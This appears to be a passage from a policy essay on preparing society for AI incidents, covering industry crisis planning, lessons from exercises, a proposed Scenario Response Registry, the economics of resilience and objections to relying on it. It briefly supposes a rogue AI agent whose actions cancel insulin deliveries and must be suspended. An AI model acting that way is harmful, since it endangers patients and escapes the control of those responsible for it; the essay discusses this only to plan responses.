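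AI companies are holding private exercises of their own. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are planning for the public and political reaction to a catastrophe. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders told her they expected one within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, who would write the laws that followed, so it may prepare the companies for hearings but would do little to restore the lost services.

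#### What an exercise can reveal

Exercises are a good way to expose practical gaps, such as an out-of-date phone number, two agencies that each expect the other to take charge, or an official who does not know which law to use. Participants can find these in an afternoon and fix many of them cheaply.

A successful exercise is weak evidence that a country would cope with a real emergency. Talking about restoring a database does not test whether the backup works, and players who know the emergency is imaginary may give orders they would hesitate to give in real life. The organisers also choose the scenario and may make it too easy. For example, if they assume that the AI developer will answer its phone, the exercise will not test what happens when it does not.

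An exercise achieves little if nobody fixes the problems it reveals. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which involved more than 900 participants over three days. The government concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not meet the demands of a severe pandemic. By June 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic, it had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations. Because the exercise assumed influenza, it also gave little attention to measures that mattered against a coronavirus, such as mass testing. The organisers of an AI exercise should therefore make a named person responsible for fixing each problem, then run the exercise again with a different scenario once the fixes are done.

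### The coordination gap

Exercises and response teams cost money that governments and companies could spend on prevention. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the current balance favours prevention too heavily, and that even 99% reliable prevention will sometimes fail. If safeguards have a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 independent threats, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Building response capacity also doesn't require anyone to predict the cause of an incident. A hospital that can still order medicine by phone is better prepared for a rogue agent, a criminal attack or a software fault.

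The leading developers' safety policies contain triggers that, for example, require the company to strengthen its safeguards or delay release when a model reaches a certain level of ability. But these triggers concern the company's own decisions. A cloud provider, a power company and a regulator may not know what the developer would do in a crisis, or what it would expect of them. Mengesha calls this the coordination gap.

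He thinks the gap persists because everyone benefits from a well-prepared society, but a company that slows down or pays for standby staff bears the cost alone. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments based on climate change, groups stopped investing enough to avoid a shared disaster when they did not know the exact danger threshold, although everyone would have been better off cooperating.

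Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose a set of emergency scenarios, and a public authority would publish them. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan setting out what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to look for gaps. Sensitive details could stay confidential. To discourage empty promises, companies could post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

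In the hypothetical insulin case, the medical distributor might have planned to ask the American cloud provider to suspend the agent, while the provider planned to wait for the account holder or a legal order. Anyone comparing the two plans would have seen the conflict before any deliveries were cancelled. The registry could start small, with willing participants in one country, a few scenarios and regular exercises.

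Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file plans they had no intention or ability to carry out, that the scenarios might be the wrong ones, and that industry might influence which scenarios are chosen. Having many plans on file could also create false confidence. The exercises are the most important part of the proposal because they would show whether a company could do what it had promised.

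### Resilience as a national advantage

The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes an economic case for resilience. Jackson expects AI accidents to become routine because companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems already too complex for anyone to foresee every failure. The benefit that matters to a country is then what remains after paying for the damage, so a country that adopts advanced AI later but handles accidents better could eventually overtake the leader. Jackson notes that the American and Chinese AI strategies include measures to manage risk but do not treat them as a source of national advantage.

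He illustrates the point with a follower whose damage costs are 5% lower than the leader's. How soon the follower catches up depends heavily on the size of those costs. Suppose AI brings each country $100 billion a year in benefits and causes the leader $90 billion a year in damage. The leader gains $10 billion a year and the follower $14.5 billion, so a follower that starts five years late catches up about 16 years after the leader began. If the leader's damage is only $20 billion a year, catching up takes more than 400 years.

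The example also leaves out the cost of resilience. Jackson's argument is therefore strongest if AI accidents become very expensive. If accidents stay as minor as most of those in 2026, it gives a country little competitive reason to prepare. Some measures he recommends, such as limiting how many orders an agent can place in an hour, are cheap enough to be worthwhile anyway. Keeping a way to run essential infrastructure without AI costs more, but it protects against failures that would otherwise be hard to repair.

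### The case against relying on resilience

Some harms leave no time to respond, or cannot be undone. A company can shut down an agent and restore its files, but it cannot recall stolen model weights once they have spread, and nobody can reverse the deaths caused by an engineered virus. Defenders of resilience largely accept this. Mengesha agrees that prevention should take priority for threats to human survival, and Jackson leaves extinction out of his scenarios. The dispute is mainly about serious but survivable harms that leave time to act between the first sign and the worst damage.

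The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that many resilience measures are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation. Some defences could also help attackers, since a criminal can use the same tool that a hospital uses to find software flaws. These are reasons to test the measures rather than abandon them, but also reasons not to accept a weaker safeguard today in return for an untested response plan.

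Another objection is that the public pays for resilience. Developers bear only part of the harm their systems may cause, as the safety report notes, so they have limited reason to invest in protecting everyone else. The sums spent so far are small. Britain's AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but technical work on AI resilience is only one of several causes that money will support.

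The promise of resilience can also become an excuse for weak prevention. Simons and colleagues warn that this promise may make harmful technology seem inevitable and leave the people downstream to adjust. They found a mild version of this at Microsoft, whose guidance shifted responsibility for safe use towards customers.

Public spending on resilience could make a company less careful. Suppose a developer can spend $30 million on containment that would prevent an expected $100 million of damage, and the law makes it pay 40% of any damage. The developer buys the containment because doing so saves it $40 million in liability. Now suppose the government's preparations halve the expected damage to $50 million. The developer's share falls to $20 million, which is less than the containment costs, so it doesn't buy it. Society ends up with $50 million of damage that $30 million of containment would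 have prevented, and has also paid for the preparations. To restore the incentive in this example, the law would have to make the developer pay more than 60% of the damage, or require the containment.
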